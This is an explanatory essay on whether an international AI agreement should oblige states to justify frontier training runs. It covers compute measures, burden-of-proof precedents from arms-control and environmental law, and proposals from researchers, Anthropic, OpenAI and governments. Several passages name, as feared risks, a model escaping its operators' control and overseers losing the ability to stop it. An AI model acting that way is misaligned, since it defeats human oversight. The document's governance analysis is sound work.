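# Should an international AI agreement require states to justify frontier training?

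## What would it mean for a state to justify a training run?

A duty to justify frontier training would require a state to give reasons and evidence for a very large AI training run before the run counted as permitted. Some proposals for international agreements on advanced AI include such a duty. Under most prohibitions, by contrast, a state may go ahead until somebody shows that it has broken a rule. The two arrangements should give much the same result where good evidence exists, but they give different results where it is missing. Good evidence about AI training is often missing because developers publish little about their largest runs and one run can serve many purposes.

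### What a training run is

Training is the stage at which an AI model acquires its abilities. A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a very long list of adjustable numbers. A computer program feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. The program repeats these steps over a large amount of text. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares that amount to a significant share of everything on the internet. A frontier training run is one that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable models of its time.

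Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes. A single calculation, such as one multiplication, is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and recent frontier runs take around 10²⁶ of them, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ostrovsky calculates that if every person on Earth did one each second, this would take about 400 million years. The figure is a total, not a speed, but the two are easy to confuse. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European rules, describes training compute as operations "per second".

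A training run's total compute depends on how many chips it uses, for how long, and how many operations each chip completes per second. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives roughly 560 trillion operations per second for each chip, and at that rate 100,000 chips would need a little over 100 days. These numbers are uncertain because Epoch AI relied on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes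 that the exact compute behind most frontier models is often proprietary. Larger runs may well have taken place without outsiders knowing their size.

Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and describes the intended product as "a general assistant". Its government has joined an agreement that forbids training models to attack other states' computer networks, and a rival member suspects that this is the purpose of the run.

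A state may describe a training run truthfully and still tell a rival very little about what the model is for. Training that makes a model better at finding mistakes in software helps both a firm that wants to repair them and an intelligence service that wants to exploit them. The same training data can include medical papers, commercial contracts and military manuals, and the chips do the same kind of arithmetic on all of it. Much of the difference between a hospital's model and an army's comes later, from smaller rounds of training and from the data and tools that the operator connects. The European Commission faced a version of this problem when it had to say which models count as general-purpose. According to WilmerHale, it concluded that a precise list of capabilities or tasks was not feasible, and it used the amount of training compute as its main indicator instead.

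### Prohibiting by purpose

Negotiators faced a similar difficulty with biological weapons. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), states undertake never to develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic ...". Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion because it prohibits things according to their purpose rather than by a fixed list. A vaccine laboratory can therefore lawfully keep anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a weapons programme. The rule also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

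*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the arms control specialist Goldblat (1997), records how the negotiators understood these terms. "Prophylactic" covers diagnosis, therapy and immunisation. "Protective" covers items such as masks, air filters and decontamination equipment, but not keeping agents for deterrence or retaliation. The meaning of "other peaceful purposes" remained unclear. The later Chemical Weapons Convention takes the same approach. *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, by Chayes, Meselson and Smith, explains that toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for purposes the treaty does not prohibit and holds them in types and quantities consistent with those purposes.

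The phrase in Article I does not specify who must prove the justification. Other parts of the biological treaty leave the accuser to supply most of the proof. Under Article VI, a state that complains to the United Nations Security Council should include "all possible evidence" that its complaint is valid. Goldblat points out that few states can collect such evidence and that the Council may refuse to consider a complaint without it. Parties to the treaty have no obligation to declare which agents they hold or what they use them for. Goldblat concludes that the requirement of justification "does not carry sufficient weight". The treaty therefore offers useful wording, but not a precedent for making a state come forward and defend its own activities.

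The Biological Weapons Convention also sets a weak standard for how good a justification has to be. Raxter argues in *A Dangerous Loophole* (2021) that, on the ordinary meaning of "no justification", a state can escape the prohibition by pointing to any justification, however minor. If an AI agreement used the same wording, a state could justify a training run simply by saying it was building "a general assistant", since any capable model has some peaceful use.

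The reference to quantities does not solve the problem, even though operations are easier to count than bacteria. Goldblat found no agreed standard for how much of an agent a peaceful programme needs, and there is no obvious figure for how many FLOP an honest assistant needs. Any such figure would soon be out of date, because Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased the compute behind frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020.

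### Four choices inside the duty

To give the duty force, a drafter would have to make four choices, beginning with who carries the burden of proof and therefore loses if the evidence is insufficient. European law already shifts this burden to developers on the basis of size alone. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, 2025). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer may contest the presumption. The regulator does not have to demonstrate the danger first. The presumption would cover the planned assistant, which is at fifty times the threshold.

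The drafter must also decide what the state has to show. A purpose justification shows what the run is for. For the assistant, it might list the expected customers, describe the training data and give the terms on which the country's armed forces could use the model. A safety justification shows that the run's risks are acceptable, whatever its purpose. It would cover whether the finished model could help someone break into a power grid or could escape its operators' control, and what the company has done about either risk. A developer might present this as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

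A training run can have an acceptable purpose without being safe, or be safe without having an acceptable purpose. A model that a company builds in good faith for hospitals may be dangerous if others use it, while a model built for a forbidden military purpose may be reliable and well guarded. The European duties concern safety, so a developer could not meet them by naming a harmless purpose. They require developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model.

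Justification also depends on the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. In domestic law, standards range from a plausible account, to "more likely than not" in many civil cases, to near-certainty in criminal cases. The standard matters as much as the burden of proof. Under a weak standard, a state that carries the burden has to do almost nothing, and might only need to describe the model as "a general assistant" in an official document. If the standard approaches certainty, the duty comes close to a ban, because nobody can rule out every misuse of a model with general abilities.

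Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens if the side with the burden of proof doesn't provide enough evidence. The run might have to stop, or shrink, or continue with inspectors on site, or a political council might take over the decision. In the European case the consequence is fairly mild. A developer that fails to rebut the presumption may still train its model, but must take on the additional duties. A treaty that shifted the burden in the same way but required a halt would be much harsher.

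### Why the state answers for a company's run

Companies, not governments, carry out most frontier training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five of the world's top frontier developers, all of them companies or parts of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

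A treaty, however, binds the states that join it, not companies. Treaties usually address this by making each state responsible for what happens under its authority. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires every member to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities within its territory and "under its control anywhere". Goldblat reads "anywhere" as covering even transnational corporations that operate in countries outside the treaty, if they remain under a member's jurisdiction or control. In practice, states meet this obligation through domestic law. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in his introductory note to the convention for the United Nations, mentions measures ranging from export controls to criminal penalties.

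For the assistant, the government would need a statute requiring the company to hand over its training plan and test results. Officials would check them and file the justification in the state's own name. If the company had misled them, the state would still answer to the other members for an unfounded claim. This would also prevent a government from moving a military run into a private firm and disclaiming it. The weak point is that some states may not adopt the necessary statute. Goldblat found that not all members of the Biological Weapons Convention had taken the measures that Article IV requires, and a state that cannot compel its own developers has little to put in a justification.

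### One run under four rules

Diplomats have several instruments short of a full duty to justify, and they are easy to confuse. A notification reports that a run of a certain size will start on a certain date. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has, does or plans, and may cover much more than one run. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange declarations on their biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. One of the forms listed by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is headed "Nothing to declare". A state can fill in all the forms without giving any reasons, and many states do not fill them in; 48 members submitted theirs for 2016. A justification adds reasons and evidence that others can dispute. Prior approval adds a decision, so the run cannot start until some body approves it.

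The table applies four possible rules to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant. In each case, the agreement forbids training for network attacks, and the rival suspects that this is the purpose of the training run.

| Rule | The training state must | The rival must | If nobody can prove anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A ban that accusers must prove was broken | Do nothing in advance | Find evidence of the forbidden purpose | The training state wins and the run goes ahead |
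| (b) Notification only | Report the run and its size | Prove the forbidden purpose, or prove that a run went unreported | The training state wins, if it sent the notice |
| (c) Justification open to challenge | File reasons and evidence, and defend them | Raise a challenge in time | The rival wins if it challenged; otherwise the run goes ahead |
| (d) Prior approval | Convince the approving body before the start | Do nothing | The training state loses and the run does not start |

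Under rule (a), the rival may have plenty of evidence, but most of it would not prove its case. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permit records. A rival could use such material and the electricity supply to argue that somebody had carried out an enormous computation. None of this would show what the computation was for, so to win, the rival would need something like an internal document, a witness or access to the model.

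Rule (b) creates a second kind of breach, and one that is easier to prove. The European version gives an idea of the content. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or when they expect it to, and must supply the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. With a similar rule in a treaty, a rival that discovered an unreported run above the threshold would have shown a violation without knowing anything about its purpose. Against a state that reports honestly, the rival learns that the run exists and how big it is, and is otherwise no better placed than before. (A plain limit on computing power would not ask for reasons either, but it would forbid the larger runs instead of announcing them.)

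Under rule (c), a government can no longer justify a run just by labeling the model "a general assistant". It files its evidence, and the run may begin after a fixed period, say thirty days, unless another member objects. The agreement would probably have to require something of objectors too, perhaps that they raise a specific doubt, such as a contract with a military cyber unit that the file leaves out. Otherwise rivals could hold up every run simply by objecting. Once a member raises such a doubt, the declaring state has to meet the agreed standard, and any remaining uncertainty counts against it. But a file with little evidence can still succeed if nobody objects, so the rule depends heavily on whether other members employ people who can assess the evidence.

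Under rule (d), a run cannot start until the approving body approves it, even if nobody objects. Uncertainty would therefore block a harmless assistant as well as a weapon. Waiting for approval also delays the run. Epoch AI estimated that the Grok 4 run cost roughly $2 per chip-hour, and at that price 100,000 idle chips cost about $4.8 million a day. A thirty-day review could add up to $145 million to a run of this size, or nearly 30% of its estimated cost, although a company that knew the timetable would presumably use the chips for other work during the review.

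## Who has proposed that training be justified in advance?

Researchers, groups of scientists and AI companies have all proposed that developers make a case before they train or release the most capable models. Most want evidence that the model will be safe, and most would have a company give that evidence to its own government. A few would add an international body to check on the governments. None of these proposals sets out in detail a duty for a state to tell other states what a training run is for and to defend that purpose.

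### From notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most detailed sequence of requirements. At first, companies would only notify their government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, regulators would require a risk assessment before each run, and a company might have to submit "a structured case that the training run is acceptably safe", similar to the documents that operators of nuclear power plants already prepare. Eventually a regulator would have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

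Belfield writes that a training run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low enough. Governments would enforce this partly by allowing only developers that accept oversight to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant would fall under these rules, since Belfield takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Its developer would probably file evidence of the model's expected abilities and risks, details of its information security, and a plan for testing. A regulator could use this safety justification to assess the model's risks, but would not learn from it who wants the model or what the armed forces may do with it.

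Belfield expects little extra work for companies, because they already assess risks when they plan such an expensive project. He may be right about the paperwork, but companies would have limited evidence to put in a safety case before training, and much of it would have to be forecasts. Belfield himself notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, which he gives as a reason for governments to use compute as their trigger.

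Belfield would bring other states into the plan through an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Governments would build the new agency out of their existing network of AI safety institutes. They would evaluate frontier models first and run trial inspections of data centres last. Under a companion agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its domestic rules.

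A state would therefore have to prove to outsiders that it regulates its companies properly, without having to defend each training run. In the case of the assistant, the suspicious rival could learn that the other government had a competent regulator, but would not necessarily see the company's file.

### Treaties that start from a threshold

Some proposals would give an international body power over individual projects. An early example, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), called for an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. OpenAI did not list approval before training among these powers.

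*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Once development passed a compute threshold, the treaty would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Foreign experts would have more power over a single run than in Belfield's plan, because the network itself could stop the work. It is less clear whether inconclusive audits would lead to a pause, because the treaty could require the institutes to establish that the risks are "unacceptable" or the developer to show that they are not.

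Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who bears the burden of proof. In their account, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

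The choice matters a great deal now because the tests are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The proposals in the review also set their thresholds at very different levels:

- Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP.
- Bilge suggests 10²³.
- Trager and his co-authors suggest 10²⁴.
- PauseAI, a campaign group, suggests 10²⁵.

The assistant would exceed all of them. Under Bilge's treaty its developer could not justify the run at all. A joint international laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. (A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, also relies on limits to computing power.)

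Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available. Somebody would presumably have to show that the mechanisms were available, but that is a claim about the state of the science, which one company's training plan would not settle.

### How high to set the standard

Scientists from China and Western countries have met several times as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that developers must demonstrate to their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines defined in an earlier IDAIS statement from Beijing. Models below an agreed warning level of capability would need only limited testing. Above that level, developers would submit a "high-confidence safety case",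 which the scientists describe as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

This is a much higher standard than "acceptably safe", and perhaps nobody could meet it yet for the most advanced systems. According to the same statement, researchers have not developed the science needed to control them. A state that applied the standard strictly before training would in effect forbid the run until the science improved.

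However, IDAIS applies it mainly before deployment. On training, the scientists say only that states "could" have independent experts approve a safety case before a developer trains a model further. This seems to mean a model that already exists and has passed a warning level. The developer might be able to complete its first large run without submitting a case, and would then need approval to continue.

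IDAIS also recommends an international body to bring safety authorities together, which could eventually set standards for checking how states apply the rules at home. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The scientists want research on ways to check safety claims, and they expect states may one day verify what other states say, including "declarations of significant training runs". This is the closest the statement comes to a duty between states, and the scientists do not ask states to justify the runs they declare.

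### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

In 2026 leading companies began to call for similar duties on themselves and their competitors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, first proposed a check before release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's framework, published in June and aimed mainly at the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would look for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this with the technical inspections that aircraft must pass.

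In September, an Anthropic co-founder suggested that each frontier developer give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators.

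Embedded evaluators could make a justification more credible. If a developer changed the training data halfway through, a justification written before the run would not reveal it, but a person with access to the project might notice. Amodei would have the evaluators check and report, so they would supply evidence to whoever judged the run. They would work inside one company at a time, and a foreign government would learn their findings only if someone shared them.

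Amodei went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline for legislation would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. In about five months, Anthropic had moved from proposing a check before release to proposing one before training.

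The outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This resembles the review period in a system of prior approval, but it restricts the use of a finished model, so it would not by itself delay a training run that engineers had prepared without that model's help.

Critics have attacked the standard such rules would enforce. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and calls Anthropic's level of safety "woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, a regulator that adopted the best current practice as its standard would approve runs it ought to stop. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.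 Under such a ban, a developer could not get such a model approved by writing a better assessment.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, write that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, developers would have to show that they can monitor what their models do. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

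The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the model at 0.76 as someone choosing among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

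A perplexity limit has one advantage over a compute threshold, because perplexity measures something about the model itself and two runs of the same size can produce models of different quality. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. But a state that wanted to know before a run started whether it would reach the limit would have to rely on the developer's forecast.

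It would also be hard for a rival to check. Pachocki's figures come from a test on OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders do not have, and he concedes that results are hard to compare between companies that use different data. Perplexity also does not reflect some improvements. Teaching models to reason step by step made them much more capable without lowering their perplexity.

The largest gap is that OpenAI does not say who would decide whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient, so although a developer would in theory bear the burden of proof, nobody could rule that it had failed to meet it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, notes that Pachocki specified neither the milestone nor how anyone would measure or verify it. Altman called the later proposal "a high-level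 idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI had at least named an international authority as the inspector.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have accepted much less. China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require providers to use lawfully sourced training data, but they exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public in China. A Chinese company could train a model as large as the assistant for internal use without justifying the run under these measures. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not binding. Belfield mentions a draft general AI law for China that would tie extra scrutiny to training compute, as the EU's AI Act does.

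The United States and China have started talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 September that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. Washington had also proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

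An incident alert comes only after something has gone wrong, so if the assistant's training went smoothly, the rival would receive no message about it, whatever the model was for. Even the alert procedure was unsettled shortly before the presidents met in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

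Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his statement and a Chinese account in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The agreement Bessent described concerns what AI is for, but it limits how armed forces use a finished system. Either country could still train a military model without having to show the other anything about it.

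Trump and Xi produced little else that a drafter could use. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the two sides had announced no major breakthrough. Trump also said that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

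Belfield wants states to earn access to chips by regulating AI well, but the US-China dispute over chips makes such a deal harder to reach. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. China would have little reason to accept such a deal if it expected the US to withhold the chips anyway.

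Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first. A duty to justify training would require more trust, because each government would have to hand over information about its most valuable projects before anything had gone wrong.

### Safety, size and notice

These authors probably omit a purpose justification because of the risks they fear. Most of them worry about misuse by third parties and about systems that escape human control, which a safety justification addresses. It would not address a government's suspicion that a rival is building a weapon.

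A drafter who wanted states to justify the purpose of their training runs could still borrow from existing proposals. Under Belfield's plan, developers submit a file before training, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let international overseers halt the work. The drafter would have to add a requirement that states explain what each run is for.

| Proposal or agreement | Who must show something | To whom | When | What |
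|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's domestic rules | The developer | Its own government | Before a training run | Notice at first, then safety |
| Belfield's international agency | The state | The agency | Before it may import advanced chips | That its domestic rules meet the agreed safeguards |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A developer above the compute threshold | An international network of safety institutes | During development | Safety, information security and governance |
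| IDAIS statement | A developer above the warning level | Domestic authorities and independent experts | Before deployment, possibly before further training | Safety, with high confidence |
| Amodei's outline of November 2026 | The developer | The government and independent evaluators | Before training and before internal use | Safety |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | The developer | Not specified | Before passing a capability threshold | Safeguards, starting with monitoring |
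| China's Interim Measures | The provider of a public service | Chinese regulators | When it offers the service in China | Compliance with rules on content and data |
| US–China alert channel | Either state | The other state | After a serious incident | Notice of the incident |

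## Why should the state that trains carry the burden?

International law normally puts the burden of proof on the accuser. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that judges cannot presume restrictions on the independence of states. Lawyers usually take this to mean that a state may do anything that no rule forbids, so a government that trains a frontier model owes its rivals no explanation unless it has agreed to give one. There are three arguments for a treaty that changes this: the training state holds the evidence, some harms are permanent, and outsiders cannot tell a permitted run from a prohibited one by looking at the chips. Each argument supports a somewhat different duty.

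### The training state holds the evidence

The information argument comes from environmental law, and a dissenting judge in a case about nuclear tests made it most clearly. In 1973, New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, over French tests in the Pacific. After France committed to stop testing in the atmosphere, the Court closed the case in 1974, but it allowed New Zealand to return if anything affected the basis of the judgment.

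In 1995 New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice over France's new series of underground nuclear tests. The judges rejected its request by 12 votes to 3. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, they found that only new tests in the atmosphere would have affected the 1974 judgment. They did not decide whether France had to prove the underground tests safe or New Zealand had to prove them unsafe.

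Judge Weeramantry took up that question in his dissent from the ICJ's (1995) order. He pointed out that France had all the direct information. It had allowed three limited scientific visits to Mururoa atoll and none to Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger explosions. One visiting team concluded that water could carry radioactive material out of the rock in less than 1,000 years, and another put the time at 100 to 300 years. France replied that the tests were safe and that Mururoa was less radioactive than Paris.

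Weeramantry wrote that the Court could either ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to make the danger plausible, or treat the danger as established at this preliminary stage unless France proved that the tests were safe. He thought international law already supported the second approach, which reversed the burden, well enough for the Court to use it. But he placed the burden on New Zealand and found that New Zealand had met it.

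He also noted that France could have ended the dispute with an environmental impact assessment, if the tests were as safe as it claimed. Similarly, the state training the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant could end a dispute over it by providing evidence, if the training is as safe as the state claims. Its government could easily obtain the customer contracts and the training plan from the company, while a rival might need spies to get them.

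Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might threaten human survival. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They find it logical to shift the burden of proof to AI developers, who should fully understand the threat from a product before they market it. But they acknowledge that reading the principle to reverse the burden does not yet have enough international support.

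Their proposal is about companies that want to sell a product, so it does not directly cover a state that wants to allow a training run, though a treaty could make the state answer for the company. Extending the duty from sale back to training needs a further reason. They argue that developers can deal with the risks effectively only at the design stage.

The information argument is stronger for requiring a state to justify a model's purpose than for requiring it to justify the model's safety. A developer knows who ordered the model and what they want it for, but may know much less about what the model will be able to do. A state that had to prove safety before training might therefore have to produce evidence that nobody has.

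Even so, the developer can run tests that outsiders cannot, and it currently loses little by not publishing the results. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* reports that the research group Concordia AI found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. If missing evidence counted against a developer's government, that government would have a reason to demand the results.

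### Some harms are permanent

The irreversibility argument is that an approving body can correct the mistake of refusing a harmless run, because the developer can apply again with better evidence, but may have no chance to correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. Druzin and colleagues argue that humanity might have only one opportunity to get the control of highly capable AI right, because people who lost control might never regain it. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting for conclusive proof that an AI is dangerous would likewise be pointless if the proof were the disaster itself.

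This argument would hold even if every state had the same information. But training usually doesn't make a harm permanent. A developer can delete a dangerous model that has never left its own computers, but it can't recall one that has been stolen, published, or escaped its control. Irreversibility therefore supports a check before training mainly where one of these could happen before the developer finishes testing. For other runs, a check before release would catch the same danger and delay less work.

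### The chips do not show the purpose

Chips do the same kind of arithmetic whatever the model is for, so a rival state cannot tell what is being trained just by observing the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how outsiders could check that a developer was following a safety case approved by an international body. They would repeat part of the training computation to see whether it matched the process the developer had declared. If this was not enough, international inspectors might have to review the code. According to the paper, the approach should work if engineers develop the right technologies.

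All these checks begin with something that only the training state or its developer can supply, such as the training plan, the data or the code. If the accuser had the burden of proof and the training state refused to cooperate, the checks could not start and the run would go ahead. If the training state had the burden, its refusal would count against it. (Whether even a cooperative state could prove that a forbidden purpose was absent is a separate difficulty.)

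### What the Court decided in *Pulp Mills*

The main legal authority on the other side is the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty about the river required a precautionary approach, which reversed the burden of proof. Uruguay answered that nothing in the treaty explicitly did so.

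The Court agreed with Uruguay. It held that a party which asserts a fact must prove it, and that a precautionary approach might help judges interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden. The Court also expected the accused state to provide evidence in its possession. This partly answers the information argument, because a government could not withhold its files, but the accuser would still lose if the evidence were inconclusive.

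The ICJ did find that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while planning the mills, but that it had not breached its substantive duties to protect the environment. Payne adds that the Court recognised environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law. A similar duty for AI would be a compromise. The government would have to study the risks that a training run posed to other countries before the run started, but could still go ahead if doubts remained.

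*Pulp Mills* does not prevent states from writing a reversed burden of proof into a new treaty. Both Weeramantry and Druzin et al. cite the 1992 convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic. France and the United Kingdom could keep the option of dumping some radioactive waste at sea only if they reported to the convention's commission the results of scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. This is a better precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention because it required states to provide evidence, but it covered only one activity, which scientists could study with established methods.

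A drafter would be unwise to rely on the word "precautionary" alone to shift the burden of proof. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (Ambrus, 2012) notes that one interpretation of the principle does shift the burden in decisions between states, but that its precise meaning remains uncertain. The treaty would therefore have to state who must prove what, and governments might then refuse to sign it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers requiring states to get approval from a council of experts before relaxing limits on AI, and concludes that states would see this as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join. A body that could refuse individual training runs would probably meet at least as much resistance.

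### When refusal is the better choice

Whether doubt should lead to refusal depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a run is harmful, H the harm if the approving body wrongly allows it, and B the benefit lost if the body wrongly refuses it. The expected loss from allowing the run is p × H. The expected loss from refusing it is (1 − p) × B, since refusal costs something only if the run was harmless. Refusal is therefore better when

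p > B / (B + H).

Suppose that B is 1 and H is 99. Refusing a run is then better than allowing it whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If one of a hundred runs that look identical from outside is harmful, refusing them all gives up 99 benefits worth 1 each and avoids one harm worth 99, so refusing them all is as good as allowing them all. A state with the burden of proof would have to show that its run was at least 99% likely to be harmless, which is close to the standard for a criminal conviction.

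If rivals may continue training, a state whose run is refused loses the product and also falls behind, so B might be 50. The threshold then rises to 50/149, or about 34%, and the state would only have to show that the run was about 66% likely to be harmless.

Rivals can also reduce the benefit of refusing. If a rival would cause the same harm anyway in half of the cases, refusing prevents only half of the harm on average, so H falls to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 50%.

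| Situation | B | H | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are bound by the same rule | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Rivals continue, so the state falls behind | 50 | 99 | About 34% |
| Rivals continue and would cause half of the harm anyway | 50 | 49.5 | About 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for a strict duty is much stronger if the main rivals accept it too.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate p. If everyone agreed that the risk was 60%, the approving body would refuse the run in all three situations, whoever had the burden. Suppose instead that credible estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. With a threshold of 1%, some estimates are low enough to allow the run and others are high enough to refuse it, so the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. With a threshold of 34%, every estimate is low enough to allow the run, so shifting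 the burden should change nothing.

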